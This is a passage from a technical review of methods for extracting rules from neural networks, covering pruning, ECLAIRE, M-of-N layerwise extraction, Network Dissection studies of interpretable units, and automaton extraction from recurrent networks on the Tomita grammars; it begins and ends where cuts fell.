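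The version for deep networks chooses connections by their position instead of their size. For each remaining connection, it counts how many others have already gone from the two units it joins:

count(j, k) = connections removed into unit j + connections removed out of unit k

The method first tries removing the connection with the lowest count, which spreads the removals evenly, so that no unit keeps links to most of its neighbours. It retrains the network after each removal. If accuracy returns to within 1% of the original, the method keeps the removal; otherwise it restores the connection and does not try removing it again. Retraining matters because some removals cause a steep drop in accuracy before the network recovers.

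Polarisation addresses a different difficulty: a tree may need several thresholds to describe a single tanh unit. González and colleagues therefore retrained networks with a penalty on units that stay near the middle of the range. For unit n, they averaged the absolute value of its output over all |D| examples:

ρ̂ₙ = (1/|D|) · Σᵢ |aᵢₙ|

The penalty compares this average with a target ρ of 0.99 and adds up the result over all hidden units:

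β · Σₙ [ρ · log(ρ/ρ̂ₙ) + (1 − ρ) · log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂ₙ))]

With natural logarithms, a unit with an average of 0.5 contributes 0.64 to the sum, a unit with an average of 0.9 contributes 0.07, and a unit at 0.99 contributes nothing. The factor β sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. It starts at zero and rises in steps of 0.1 until accuracy falls, and the method then returns to the last acceptable weights. Because the penalty does not require a unit to use both ends of its range, a unit that always outputs 0.99 satisfies it while carrying no information. Only the check on accuracy keeps the units useful.

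### What retraining did to the rules

The test set consisted of 20 Boolean functions with six to fourteen inputs. Nineteen came from a random generator that joined groups of inputs with alternating "and" and "or", and sometimes negated a group. The twentieth was eight-input parity. Because the researchers knew each function in advance, they could check whether the extracted rules recovered it.

Every network had three hidden layers of tanh units. The first layer had twice as many units as there were inputs, the third had two, and the second had the average of those numbers, so a function with eight inputs got layers of 16, 9 and 2 units. The networks trained on all input combinations until they made no errors, so before retraining, the rules' accuracy equaled their fidelity to the network. After retraining, the two could differ slightly because pruning could lower the network's accuracy by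 up to 1%.

González and colleagues compared networks without retraining, networks with pruning only, and networks that they first polarised and then pruned. They extracted rules with DeepRED and added a step that deletes or merges rules whenever this improves accuracy. Pruning made the rules between layers much more compact. The paper prints one pair of results in full, for the function

(x₁ and x₃ and x₅) or (x₂ and not x₀ and not x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅)

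The chain of rules from the original network has 43 conditions. One of the network's hidden units corresponds to the whole second clause and another to "x₁ and x₃", but no unit corresponds to x₅ alone. The network uses two other units instead, and describing them takes 28 conditions. The chain from the polarised and pruned network has only 16 conditions. That network's first-layer units stand for "x₁ and x₃", "x₂ and not x₃", "not x₀ and not x₄", and x₅, and substitution gives exactly the original function.

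Retraining made no substantial difference to accuracy when the extraction could use all input combinations and any thresholds, but it mattered when data was scarce. The table below gives the significant results with 10%, 25% and 50% of the combinations available for extraction, with accuracy measured on the combinations left out. The sign test counts the functions on which one method wins, and the Wilcoxon test also considers the size of the differences. A Wilcoxon Z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Where the table gives wins, both tests were significant, and a dash means that the paper reports no significant difference.

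| Comparison | 10% of data | 25% of data | 50% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining, against C4.5 | – | – | – |
| Pruned, against C4.5 | Z = 2.63 | Z = 3.06, 16 wins of 20 | Z = 2.22 |
| Polarised and pruned, against C4.5 | Z = 2.52 | Z = 2.75, 14 wins of 19 | Z = 2.31 |
| Polarised and pruned with one threshold per unit, against C4.5 | – | Z = 3.40, 16 wins of 19 | – |
| Pruned, against no retraining | – | Z = 3.11, 16 wins of 19 | – |
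| Polarised and pruned, against no retraining | Z = 2.07 | – | – |

C4.5 here learns directly from inputs and answers and ignores the network's structure. In the first row, where the network was trained in the ordinary way, looking inside it gave no measurable advantage over C4.5. An advantage appeared only after pruning. With this many comparisons, one or two results just above 1.96 could be due to chance, so the results at 25%, where both tests agree, are the strongest.

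The networks had trained on every input combination, including those not used in the extraction. A pruned network's hidden units could therefore contain information about the missing cases, and DeepRED used some of it. The benefit might be smaller if the network's training had also been limited to a quarter of the cases.

### Fewer connections can make a unit harder to describe

When the extraction could use only one threshold per unit, at zero, accuracy fell clearly for networks that had been pruned but not polarised, though not for networks without retraining or those that had gone through both steps. González and colleagues conclude that when a network has fewer connections, each remaining unit encodes more logic, so a single threshold no longer captures what the unit represents.

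For example, suppose a tanh unit receives a total of p + q − 1, where p and q are each 0 or 1. It outputs about -0.76 when both are off, 0 when one is on, and 0.76 when both are on. Outputs above a threshold of -0.4 mean "p or q", outputs above 0.4 mean "p and q", and outputs between the two thresholds mean XOR. The unit can therefore represent three logical functions, but describing it takes two thresholds.

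Polarisation discourages such middle values, but the networks that González and colleagues polarised before pruning lost considerably fewer connections. This is plausibly because a unit confined to two levels can carry only one distinction, so the network needs more units and connections to hold the same logic. Polarised networks needed only one threshold per unit, and the rules between their layers were not significantly more complex despite the extra connections. The number of non-zero weights was therefore a poor guide to how simply a network could be described.

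Even the polarised network in the printed example has a second-layer unit with two roles. Values above 0.88 mean "yes" and correspond to one clause of the function. Values of -0.99 or below also mean "yes" but correspond to the other clause. Values in between mean "no".

Parity, the problem that had prompted the work, remained unsolved. With only part of the data, no version produced rules that were right more than half the time on unseen inputs, though pruning helped slightly. Having few connections is evidently not enough for generalisation. The hand-built network allows it because each unit represents the parity of a particular group of inputs, and removing connections one at a time from a trained network isn't guaranteed to produce such groups.

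Retraining also means that the rules describe the pruned network rather than the original, which is a problem for someone who wants to understand a network already in use. In these experiments the two networks could disagree only rarely, since the researchers checked accuracy on every possible input. No such check is possible for a medical network that takes a thousand continuous measurements, and the pruned version could behave differently on unusual patients.

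### ECLAIRE and the way around substitution

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, changed the extraction method instead of the network. For each hidden layer, their algorithm, ECLAIRE, learns rules that predict the network's final answer from that layer's outputs. It then marks which training examples satisfy each rule's full condition, such as "unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is at most 0.5". A second round of tree learning produces rules that predict those marks directly from the inputs. ECLAIRE combines these rules from all layers and classifies new cases by majority vote among them.

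DeepRED would replace the two conditions in that example one by one, and if it found N₁ clauses for the first and N₂ for the second, it would have to combine them into N₁ × N₂ clauses. ECLAIRE replaces both conditions together. Two rules that expand into N₁ and N₂ clauses contribute N₁ + N₂ clauses in total, and the calculation doesn't involve the hidden layers in between. With the tree learner C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to d·N³·m for d hidden layers, N training examples and m units in the widest layer, whereas DeepRED's can grow exponentially with depth.

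The table shows averages over five data splits. This version of DeepRED uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5. The last column shows a pedagogical baseline that uses the same tree learner.

| Task and hidden layers | ECLAIRE | DeepRED | Pedagogical tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs (64, 32, 16) | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 53.0%, 1 rule, under 1 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor type (128, 16) | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s |
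| Breast cancer, tissue type (128, 16) | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s |
| Gamma rays (64, 32, 16) | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s |
| Neutrinos (128, 64, 32, 16, 8) | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s |
| Letters of the alphabet (128, 64) | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s |

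The percentages measure fidelity. ECLAIRE matches or beats DeepRED on every task and is always faster. DeepRED's rule set for the neutrino task is short because its trees could split a group only if it held at least 3% of the training data, a limit set so that the method would finish in time. For each method, the researchers reported results from the setting that did best on the test data, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

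The last column is less favourable to the decompositional approach. Apart from XOR, where the baseline found nothing, ECLAIRE gained at most two percentage points of fidelity over a tree that ignored the hidden layers, and it needed between two and ten times as many rules. On the letters it was less faithful than the baseline. With CART as the tree learner, both methods reached about 85% on that task, but ECLAIRE used 3,706 rules and the baseline used 1,094. Across these five tasks, using the hidden layers improved fidelity only a little and made the rules somewhat harder to read.

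DeepRED could generalise on the hand-built parity network because each of its trees had to learn a function of only two variables. ECLAIRE also gives up this advantage. Some of its trees go straight from the inputs to conditions deep in the network, which depend on many inputs at once, and others go straight from early layers to the answer. ECLAIRE would probably need nearly all 256 cases to learn parity.

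The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of depth and width. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed more rules for larger networks and larger data sets, but the networks were trained on different tasks, so the effect of network size cannot be isolated. In the closest thing to a test, ECLAIRE used only every third hidden layer of the five-layer neutrino network, which cut the number of rules and the running time by about half with very little loss of fidelity. Most layers of that network evidently added little to what the others provided. However, this comparison varied only how much of one network ECLAIRE used, and a network trained with fewer layers might have learned something different.

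### Whether the network or the method causes the variation

DeepRED's rule counts vary widely between runs. On the XOR task, it averaged 9,150 rules, with a standard deviation of 16,010. REM-D, a more efficient version of DeepRED, averaged 3,337, with a standard deviation of 6,281. Shams and colleagues, who developed REM-D, had suggested that the counts vary because different random starting weights might lead to hidden layers that are easier or harder to interpret.

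Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, including Shams, later disputed this. A small change in the data can produce a quite different decision tree. Substitution multiplies the sizes of several trees, which multiplies their variation too. ECLAIRE adds the sizes instead, and its rule counts on the same task averaged 87 with a standard deviation of 16. If the starting weights were the main cause, ECLAIRE's counts should have varied widely as well.

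The argument is persuasive about rule counts, but it doesn't exclude a contribution from the networks, because ECLAIRE's design could hide differences between them. Extracting rules many times from one fixed network, with a different sample of the data each time, would separate the two causes. Trieu and Son also found ECLAIRE less stable than these figures suggest. On XOR networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, its rules' accuracy ranged from 99.5% on one split of the data to about 65% on another.

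### Keeping the chain of rules

Trieu and Son's own program, xDNN(ASP), avoids the growth by keeping the hidden units in the description instead of substituting for them. A rule can refer to the conclusion of another rule or to its negation. For example, computing the parity of eight inputs takes seven XOR steps, each defined with four conditions, for a total of 28 conditions, compared with 1,024 after substitution. However, the reader has to follow intermediate conditions about hidden units, which may mean nothing outside the network. Trieu and Son state that the program's length grows in proportion to the size of the network, and they concede that a long program may be hard to inspect by eye.

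They also varied the width of networks with one hidden layer, from 32 to 128 units. On the XOR task from the ECLAIRE experiments, the rules extracted from these networks were between 92.6% and 94.0% accurate. They then made the task harder by having the answer depend on the parity of three inputs instead of two. The table gives the results for this version.

| Hidden units | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy |
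|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.1% | 82.8% |
| 16 | 90.8% | 82.6% |
| 32 | 90.3% | 80.7% |
| 64 | 92.3% | 82.4% |
| 128 | 91.9% | 83.4% |

The rules did about ten percentage points worse with the third relevant input, while a tenfold change in the network's width made almost no difference. After extracting rules from the network with 128 units, Trieu and Son scored each unit by multiplying the number of rules that define its conditions by the number of times other rules use those conditions. Because only a few units scored highly, they trained a new network with ten units, using the same number of passes through the data and the same batch size.

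Similar accuracy does not establish similar fidelity. Trieu and Son calculate fidelity by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network, without checking whether the two agree on each input. Their figures are compatible with agreement on anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5% of inputs for the network with 128 units, and from 74.9% to 90.7% for the network with ten units. The rules could therefore follow one network much more closely than the other, and the table would not show it.

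## Image networks compared by layer, activation function and training

Frosst and Hinton (2017) argued in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that hidden units in deep networks usually aren't worth describing, although DeepRED, ECLAIRE and xDNN(ASP) all assume they are. People can work out what activates a unit in the first hidden layer, because its inputs are the pixels of the image, and how a unit in the last hidden layer affects the answer. A unit between those layers is connected to the image and the answer only through other units. Its effect on the next layer also depends on the rest of its own layer, so describing that unit alone reveals little about its role.

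Frosst and Hinton add that a deep network can make reliable decisions from a very large number of weak regularities in the data. Some of these regularities are real and others occur only by chance in the training set, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two.

They therefore gave up on individual units and trained a "soft" decision tree to imitate the whole network. Each branching point multiplies the pixels by its own set of weights and converts the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, a tree of depth 8 that learned only from the correct labels reached 94.45% accuracy. A tree that also learned from a network's predictions reached 96.76%, and the network itself reached 99.21%, so the two disagree on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the test images. On a data set of capital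 letters, the tree reached 81.0% and the group of networks it imitated reached 95.9%, so they disagreed at least 14.9% of the time. The trees are hard to read because a path with eight branching points involves eight sets of 784 weights.

The soft tree is a pedagogical method, so its results can't show whether Frosst and Hinton were right about hidden units. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the objection directly in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), first presented at a 2019 workshop. They measured, one layer at a time, how faithfully a rule of a given length can describe a hidden unit.

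### Finding a rule for one hidden unit

The method describes a hidden unit with a single M-of-N rule about the units that feed into it. All these units have continuous outputs, so each needs a threshold that turns its output into a condition. The method chooses thresholds by information gain, the amount by which a split reduces uncertainty about another variable. For the hidden unit, that variable is the network's answer, and for the units that feed into it, it is whether the hidden unit reaches its threshold.

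Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, gives an example with a hidden unit that computes b − a.

| a | b | Hidden unit | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0.5 | -1 | -1.5 | no |

A threshold of 0 on the hidden unit separates the answers perfectly. Two of the three examples reach that threshold, so the uncertainty before any split on the inputs is 0.92 bits (an even mix would have 1 bit). Splitting input a at 1 isolates the second example and leaves an even mix of the other two, which reduces the average uncertainty to 0.67 bits. Splitting input b at 1 reduces it to zero.

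The method then ranks the inputs by the absolute value of their weights and negates the condition for every input with a negative weight. It considers only rules that use the first N inputs in this ranking, for every possible N and M. A unit with 128 inputs has 8,256 such rules, plus "always" and "never", compared with more than 10³⁸ ways of choosing a set of inputs. Odense proved that these rules include the most accurate M-of-N rule if the inputs are binary and all their combinations are equally common. Real images don't meet this condition because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The second of two similar inputs may add little to a rule even if its weight is large.

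The search picks the rule with the lowest value of

E + βC

where E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, and C is the rule's complexity. The calculation of C starts from the number of conditions the rule would have in DNF:

M · C(N, M)

Here C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M conditions out of N. A 3-of-4 rule has a raw complexity of 3 × 4 = 12, and a 5-of-13 rule has one of 5 × 1,287 = 6,435. The method divides the logarithm of the raw complexity by the logarithm of the largest value possible for the unit, so the complexity C lies between 0 and 1. For a unit with 25 inputs, the 3-of-4 rule scores 0.14 and the 5-of-13 rule scores 0.49, so the scale compresses large differences in raw complexity. In M-of-N form, the two rules have only four and thirteen conditions.

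The factor β sets how heavily the search penalizes complexity. When β is zero, the search returns the most faithful rule it can find, however long. When β is 0.1, lowering C by 0.1 makes up for one more percentage point of error.

Both example rules describe the same first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothing (the Fashion MNIST data set). The search first found the 5-of-13 rule, then the 3-of-4 rule under a mild penalty and a single condition under a heavy one. The paper gives their errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are almost certainly fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, so the true errors are 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. Odense's thesis describes a similar unit with an error of 0.061, which he equates with 93.9% accuracy. The paper also gives an average error of "0.013%" for the final layer of its digit networks, but its table shows 98.7% accuracy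 for rules from that layer, an error of 1.3%.

The search covers only some of the possible rules, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared it on small networks with CORELS, a slower algorithm that provably finds the best list of rules for its settings. At similar complexity, the rules from their search were about 0.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than those from CORELS. CORELS ran out of memory on a DNA-sequence network with only 25 hidden units.

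### Three digit networks

The main experiment used three networks with the same layers, all trained on MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers, the first with 16 filters (sets of shared weights) and the second with 8. The third layer had 128 units that output their weighted totals unchanged, and the final softmax layer converted its totals into probabilities for the ten digits.

The first network uses ReLU in the convolutional layers and the second uses tanh. Both were trained end to end, with all layers learning together from the digit labels. The third network also uses ReLU, but its first three layers were trained as an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input without using the labels. Only the final layer was then trained on the labels.

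Changing ReLU to tanh barely affected the lowest error that rules could reach in each layer, but the rules for the tanh network could be made much simpler before their error rose noticeably. This was also true of the third layer, which has no tanh units of its own but receives its inputs from them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that the rules can be simpler because tanh flattens out at both ends, so a unit has fewer slightly relevant inputs. González and colleagues used a polarisation penalty to push units towards the same two ends.

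In both end-to-end networks, the third layer was much harder to describe than the first two. Many of its inputs seemed too weak individually to include in a rule, yet together they changed a unit's output. Frosst and Hinton had predicted something close to this.

The autoencoder's hidden layers were generally easier to describe with rules. Its second layer had a lower error than the ReLU network's at every level of complexity. The autoencoder also did better than the tanh network among medium-length rules, with 6.1% error at a complexity of 0.144 against 6.6% at 0.18. Among shorter rules, the tanh network did better, with 8.4% error at 0.048 against the autoencoder's 9.6% at 0.053.

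### The final layer

The order reversed in the final layer. In the end-to-end networks, rules with an average complexity of 0.087 had an average error of 1.3%. For a unit with 128 inputs, a 5-of-11 rule has about this complexity. Some rules used only three of the 128 inputs and often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. When the final layer was on top of the autoencoder, no rule of any length was accurate.

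Odense and d'Avila Garcez leave the reason open. A plausible one is that end-to-end training trains the 128 units to separate the digits, while an autoencoder only has to preserve the image. Its information about the digit may therefore remain spread over many units, with no small group that determines the answer. The ReLU network and the autoencoder have the same architecture and activation functions, so the difference between them comes from training. The evidence is thin, because the experiment compared one network of each kind on one task, and different starting weights might have changed some of the results.

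Odense repeated the final-layer test on other data. The table compares the most faithful rules with those the search selected at β = 0.1. The last three networks are small and have no convolutional layers.

| Data | Fidelity, no penalty | Complexity | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 40 people | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
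| Clothing | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Car evaluation | 99.9% | 0.18 | 99.7% | 0.0 |
| DNA promoters | 99.1% | 0.9 | 96.4% | 0.06 |
| Proteins in *E. coli* | 96.8% | 0.145 | 96.5% | 0.06 |

For the digits, lowering fidelity by less than one percentage point reduced the rules from more than 10²⁵ conditions in DNF to a few hundred. Someone who extracted only the most faithful rules would have concluded that this layer could not be described by rules of a manageable size.

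Fidelity is high partly because each rule concerns only one label. If all 40 people were equally common, a rule that always output "not this person" would agree with a perfect face classifier about 97.5% of the time. A similar rule for digits would agree about 90% of the time, so 98.7% is a real improvement but less impressive than it looks.

The good results also depend on which images are used to test the rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez slightly altered 1,000 digit images to fool the network, which then classified none of them correctly. When they replaced the network's output layer with extracted rules, it classified 376 correctly. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also means that the rules gave a different answer from the original network on at least 37.6% of these images.

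### Why the layers were tested separately

All these tests applied each rule to the true values of the units it refers to, taken from the network. Errors in one layer therefore couldn't spread to the next, which makes the layers comparable. However, the tests didn't directly evaluate a complete chain of rules from pixels to answer.

Such a chain would do worse. Suppose a rule in one layer refers to six units below it, and the rule for each of those units is right 94% of the time. If the errors are independent, all six conditions are correct only 69% of the time (0.94⁶), although a wrong condition does not always change the conclusion. The thresholds would also cause problems because the method chooses them separately for every rule, so one rule might test whether a unit is above 0.1 and another whether the same unit is above 0.4. Odense describes ways to make the thresholds consistent but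 did not build the chain, reasoning that its least accurate layer would limit the accuracy of the whole chain.

Only the final layer had short, faithful rules. Frosst and Hinton expected the least difficulty there, since the rules describe how the last hidden layer affects the answer. A rule such as "the digit is 7 if at least 5 of these 11 units are above their thresholds" does not explain the units themselves, so Odense combined final-layer rules with pictures that highlight the parts of an image each unit responds to.

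### Units that match a visual concept

A separate line of research asks how many units in an image network respond to something that has a name. Its experiments compare more designs than Odense and d'Avila Garcez could, but they measure units rather than rules. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which people had marked the regions that show particular objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, nearly 1,200 concepts in all. For each unit, they set a threshold that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the marked regions for every concept:

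overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since a unit that highlights as much total area as lamps occupy needs only about 8% of its highlighted area to fall on lamps. People who looked at the most strongly highlighted patches still accepted 71% of the labels for understandable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of the labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the unit labels, compared with 82% of those written by people.

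Bau and colleagues first tested whether individual units are more interpretable than mixtures of units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early deep image network, which replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network can give exactly the same answers as the original, but a method that names hidden units would have far fewer concepts to work with.

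ResNet had the most distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues conclude that deeper architectures appear to allow greater interpretability, but the comparison doesn't isolate depth, since these networks also differ in width and in how their layers connect. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges that counting distinct concepts may favour large networks. When it divides the count by the number of units, VGG comes first.

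To test width, Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. Many more concepts appeared, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point. However, they had also removed the fully connected layers that normally follow, so width was not the only change. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units added no significant number of concepts. The network may have reached the limit of what it could separate, or the task may not have required more concepts.

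### Dropout, batch normalisation and the training task

The best-controlled comparisons in *Network Dissection* keep AlexNet's architecture and its task of recognising places, and change one part of the training. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's outputs to a standard average and spread, which speeds up training.

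| Training | Network accuracy | Effect on the units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three further runs with new starting weights | about 50.0% | similar number of concepts each time |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| With batch normalisation | 50.5% | significantly fewer concepts |

The repeated runs make it unlikely that the starting weights explain the large drop under batch normalisation. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for a network's units to rotate during training, with much the same effect as the random rotation. This explanation is untested. Batch normalisation also doesn't always leave a network with few readable units, since ResNet uses it throughout and still had the most concepts of the four architectures.

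The training task also had a large effect. Networks that learned to recognise scenes had detectors for a larger number of distinct concepts than those that learned to recognise objects, possibly because a scene contains several objects. AlexNet versions that learned without human labels, for example by putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A version that learned to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its inputs contained no colour.

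### Larger networks do not have clearer units

More units might let a network give each feature its own unit, and more training data might lead it to learn features that people also use. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested both ideas with human participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. The participant then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more strongly, so guessing would score 50% on average.

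The experiment covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt, with 89 million. Some pairs had the same architecture, but one network was trained on 1 million images and the other on 400 million. Others differed in depth, width or the type of layer.

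Participants scored about 80% on all nine networks. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training data, and they scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' own accuracy varied much more, from about 60% to 85%. Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that respond to few images are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship in these networks.

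This conflicts with *Network Dissection* less directly than it may seem. Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts in one late layer, and a wider layer can contain more of them even if its average unit is no clearer. Zimmermann and colleagues drew units at random from many layers and measured how well people could predict each unit's response.

The scores also depended heavily on the choice of test images. The first version of the task used the images that produced a unit's strongest and weakest responses in the whole data set. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, at the 99th percentile of a unit's responses, scores fell sharply. They fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Participants could recognise what produces a unit's strongest responses, but they could not reliably predict how it responds to more ordinary images.

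Recent studies have found that more capable networks are not automatically more readable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six image networks and finds no significant correlation between human interpretability and accuracy in naming objects. The correlations range from -0.48 to -0.60, depending on the measure of interpretability. With only six networks, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be significant, so there could still be a moderate tendency for more accurate networks to be less readable. Among the six, DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP in accuracy but score about 8 points lower on one measure of interpretability.

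Human experiments are too expensive for routine comparisons of architectures. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) offer an automatic alternative in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. Their program collects the images that most strongly activate a unit, and a second network represents the meaning of those images as lists of numbers. The program uses these lists to calculate whether the images form a coherent group, whether they mix several concepts, and whether other units respond to similar images. This would make it practical to vary an architecture and measure every unit. But a score based only on the strongest responses can't detect the problem that appeared when Zimmermann and colleagues made their task harder.

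### From readable units to rules

An extracted rule is easier to understand when the units it refers to respond to things people can name. Suppose that three units respond to ovens, sinks and cupboards, and that the network answers "kitchen" when at least two of them are active. Labelling the units turns the rule "2 of {unit 12, unit 40, unit 77}" into "2 of {oven, sink, cupboard}", which anyone can check against a photograph. The threshold of two depends on the weights in later layers, so it can't be worked out from the labels alone.

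The extended *Network Dissection* study comes close to giving a rule when it explains individual predictions. It multiplies each unit's activity by the weight connecting it to the predicted answer, then lists the units with the largest products. For one image that a classifier labelled "gardening", these units detected a person, an arm, a plate and a potted plant. The classifier labelled another image "cutting vegetables" instead of "gardening" because a unit that detects tables responded to the ground. Such a list can expose an error, but it doesn't show which combinations of units would be enough to produce the answer, or what would change it.

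A label based on a unit's strongest responses may also be wrong at the threshold a rule uses. Bau and colleagues labelled units by the top 0.5% of their responses, while Odense and d'Avila Garcez chose the thresholds that best predict the network's answer. In their clothing network, the threshold for the first-layer unit was 0.0004, so the rules described little more than whether the unit was on at all. A unit that responds most strongly to lamps may respond weakly to many other things, so it would be wrong to label it a lamp detector in a rule with a threshold that low.

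The reverse problem arises when several units represent a concept together. The extended study lists this as a limitation, because its score compares each concept with one unit at a time. A network could therefore score poorly even if an M-of-N rule over several units identified the concept accurately. Neither research group applied the other's measurement to its own networks, so their results don't show whether the designs with the most readable units also have the shortest rules.

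## Recurrent networks and the automata extracted from them

The networks in the previous sections take an input of fixed size, such as thirteen measurements or 784 pixels, and a rule can refer to each of them by name. A recurrent network reads a string of any length, one symbol at a time, so a rule set with conditions for every position would grow with the string. The network itself doesn't grow, because it applies the same weights at every step. It keeps a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and computes a new one from the old one and the next symbol:

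new hidden vector = f(old hidden vector, next symbol)

After the last symbol, the network accepts or rejects the string based on the hidden vector. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) works the same way, but with a finite number of states instead of continuous numbers. Researchers have therefore used automata to describe recurrent networks since the early 1990s.

### A four-state automaton

In 1982, Masaru Tomita proposed seven small grammars that have become the standard test for this kind of extraction. Each grammar accepts some strings of 0s and 1s and rejects the rest. Grammar 5 accepts a string if it contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Its automaton has four states:

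| State | Symbols read so far | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | even number of 0s, even number of 1s | B | C |
| B | odd number of 0s, even number of 1s | A | D |
| C | even number of 0s, odd number of 1s | D | A |
| D | odd number of 0s, odd number of 1s | C | B |

The automaton starts in A and accepts a string if it ends there. The string 0110 takes it from A to B, D, B and back to A, so it accepts. The string 010 takes it through B and D to C, so it rejects. The automaton only has to track whether each count is odd or even, so four states are enough for strings of any length.

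The table below lists all seven grammars. The numbers of states come from Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, and the last two columns from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*. The fourth column gives the average number of symbols that must change to turn an accepted string of length 14 into a rejected one or the reverse.

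| Grammar | Accepted strings | States | Changes needed | Parameters per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 4.00 | 1,220 |
| 2 | "10" repeated | 3 | 4.00 | 1,220 |
| 3 | an even run of 0s after every odd run of 1s | 5 | 1.30 | 1,220 |
| 4 | no "000" anywhere | 4 | 1.22 | 1,220 |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 1.00 | 30,100 |
| 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 10,502 |
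| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any block may be empty) | 5 | 1.75 | 1,220 |

Grammars 5 and 6 are the hardest by this measure, although their automata are no larger than the others. A random string usually breaks grammar 1 in several places, so a network that misses one 0 will still reject most of the strings it should. Under grammar 5, however, changing any single symbol in a string of even length reverses the correct answer, as in the parity problem on which DeepRED failed with trained networks.

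### Extraction by clustering

The older method runs the trained network on many strings and records the hidden vector after every symbol. A clustering algorithm, usually k-means, sorts nearby vectors into K groups, and each group becomes a state. For each group and symbol, the method counts which groups the next vectors fall into and keeps only the most frequent transition. A standard algorithm then merges any states that no further input could tell apart.

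A K that is too small does more harm than one that is too large. With K = 3, at least one group for grammar 5 has to contain vectors from two different states. If that group mixes A and B, reading a 1 sometimes leads to C and sometimes to D, and keeping only the more frequent transition gives the wrong next state in the other cases. A K that is too large produces duplicate states, which the final step merges.

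Clustering works only if the hidden vectors for each state lie close together and apart from those for other states. The method uses the network's hidden vectors, but it treats the hidden layer as a whole and doesn't interpret individual units. Wang and colleagues therefore call it compositional and reserve "decompositional" for methods that build rules from individual units.

### Extraction by queries

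The main alternative is L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton through queries. A membership query checks whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string that the two automata classify differently.

L\* identifies states by how strings continue. For grammar 5, suppose it has asked about four beginnings, each followed by nothing, by a 0 and by a 1:

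| Beginning | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject | reject |
| 0 | reject | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| 01 | reject | reject | reject |

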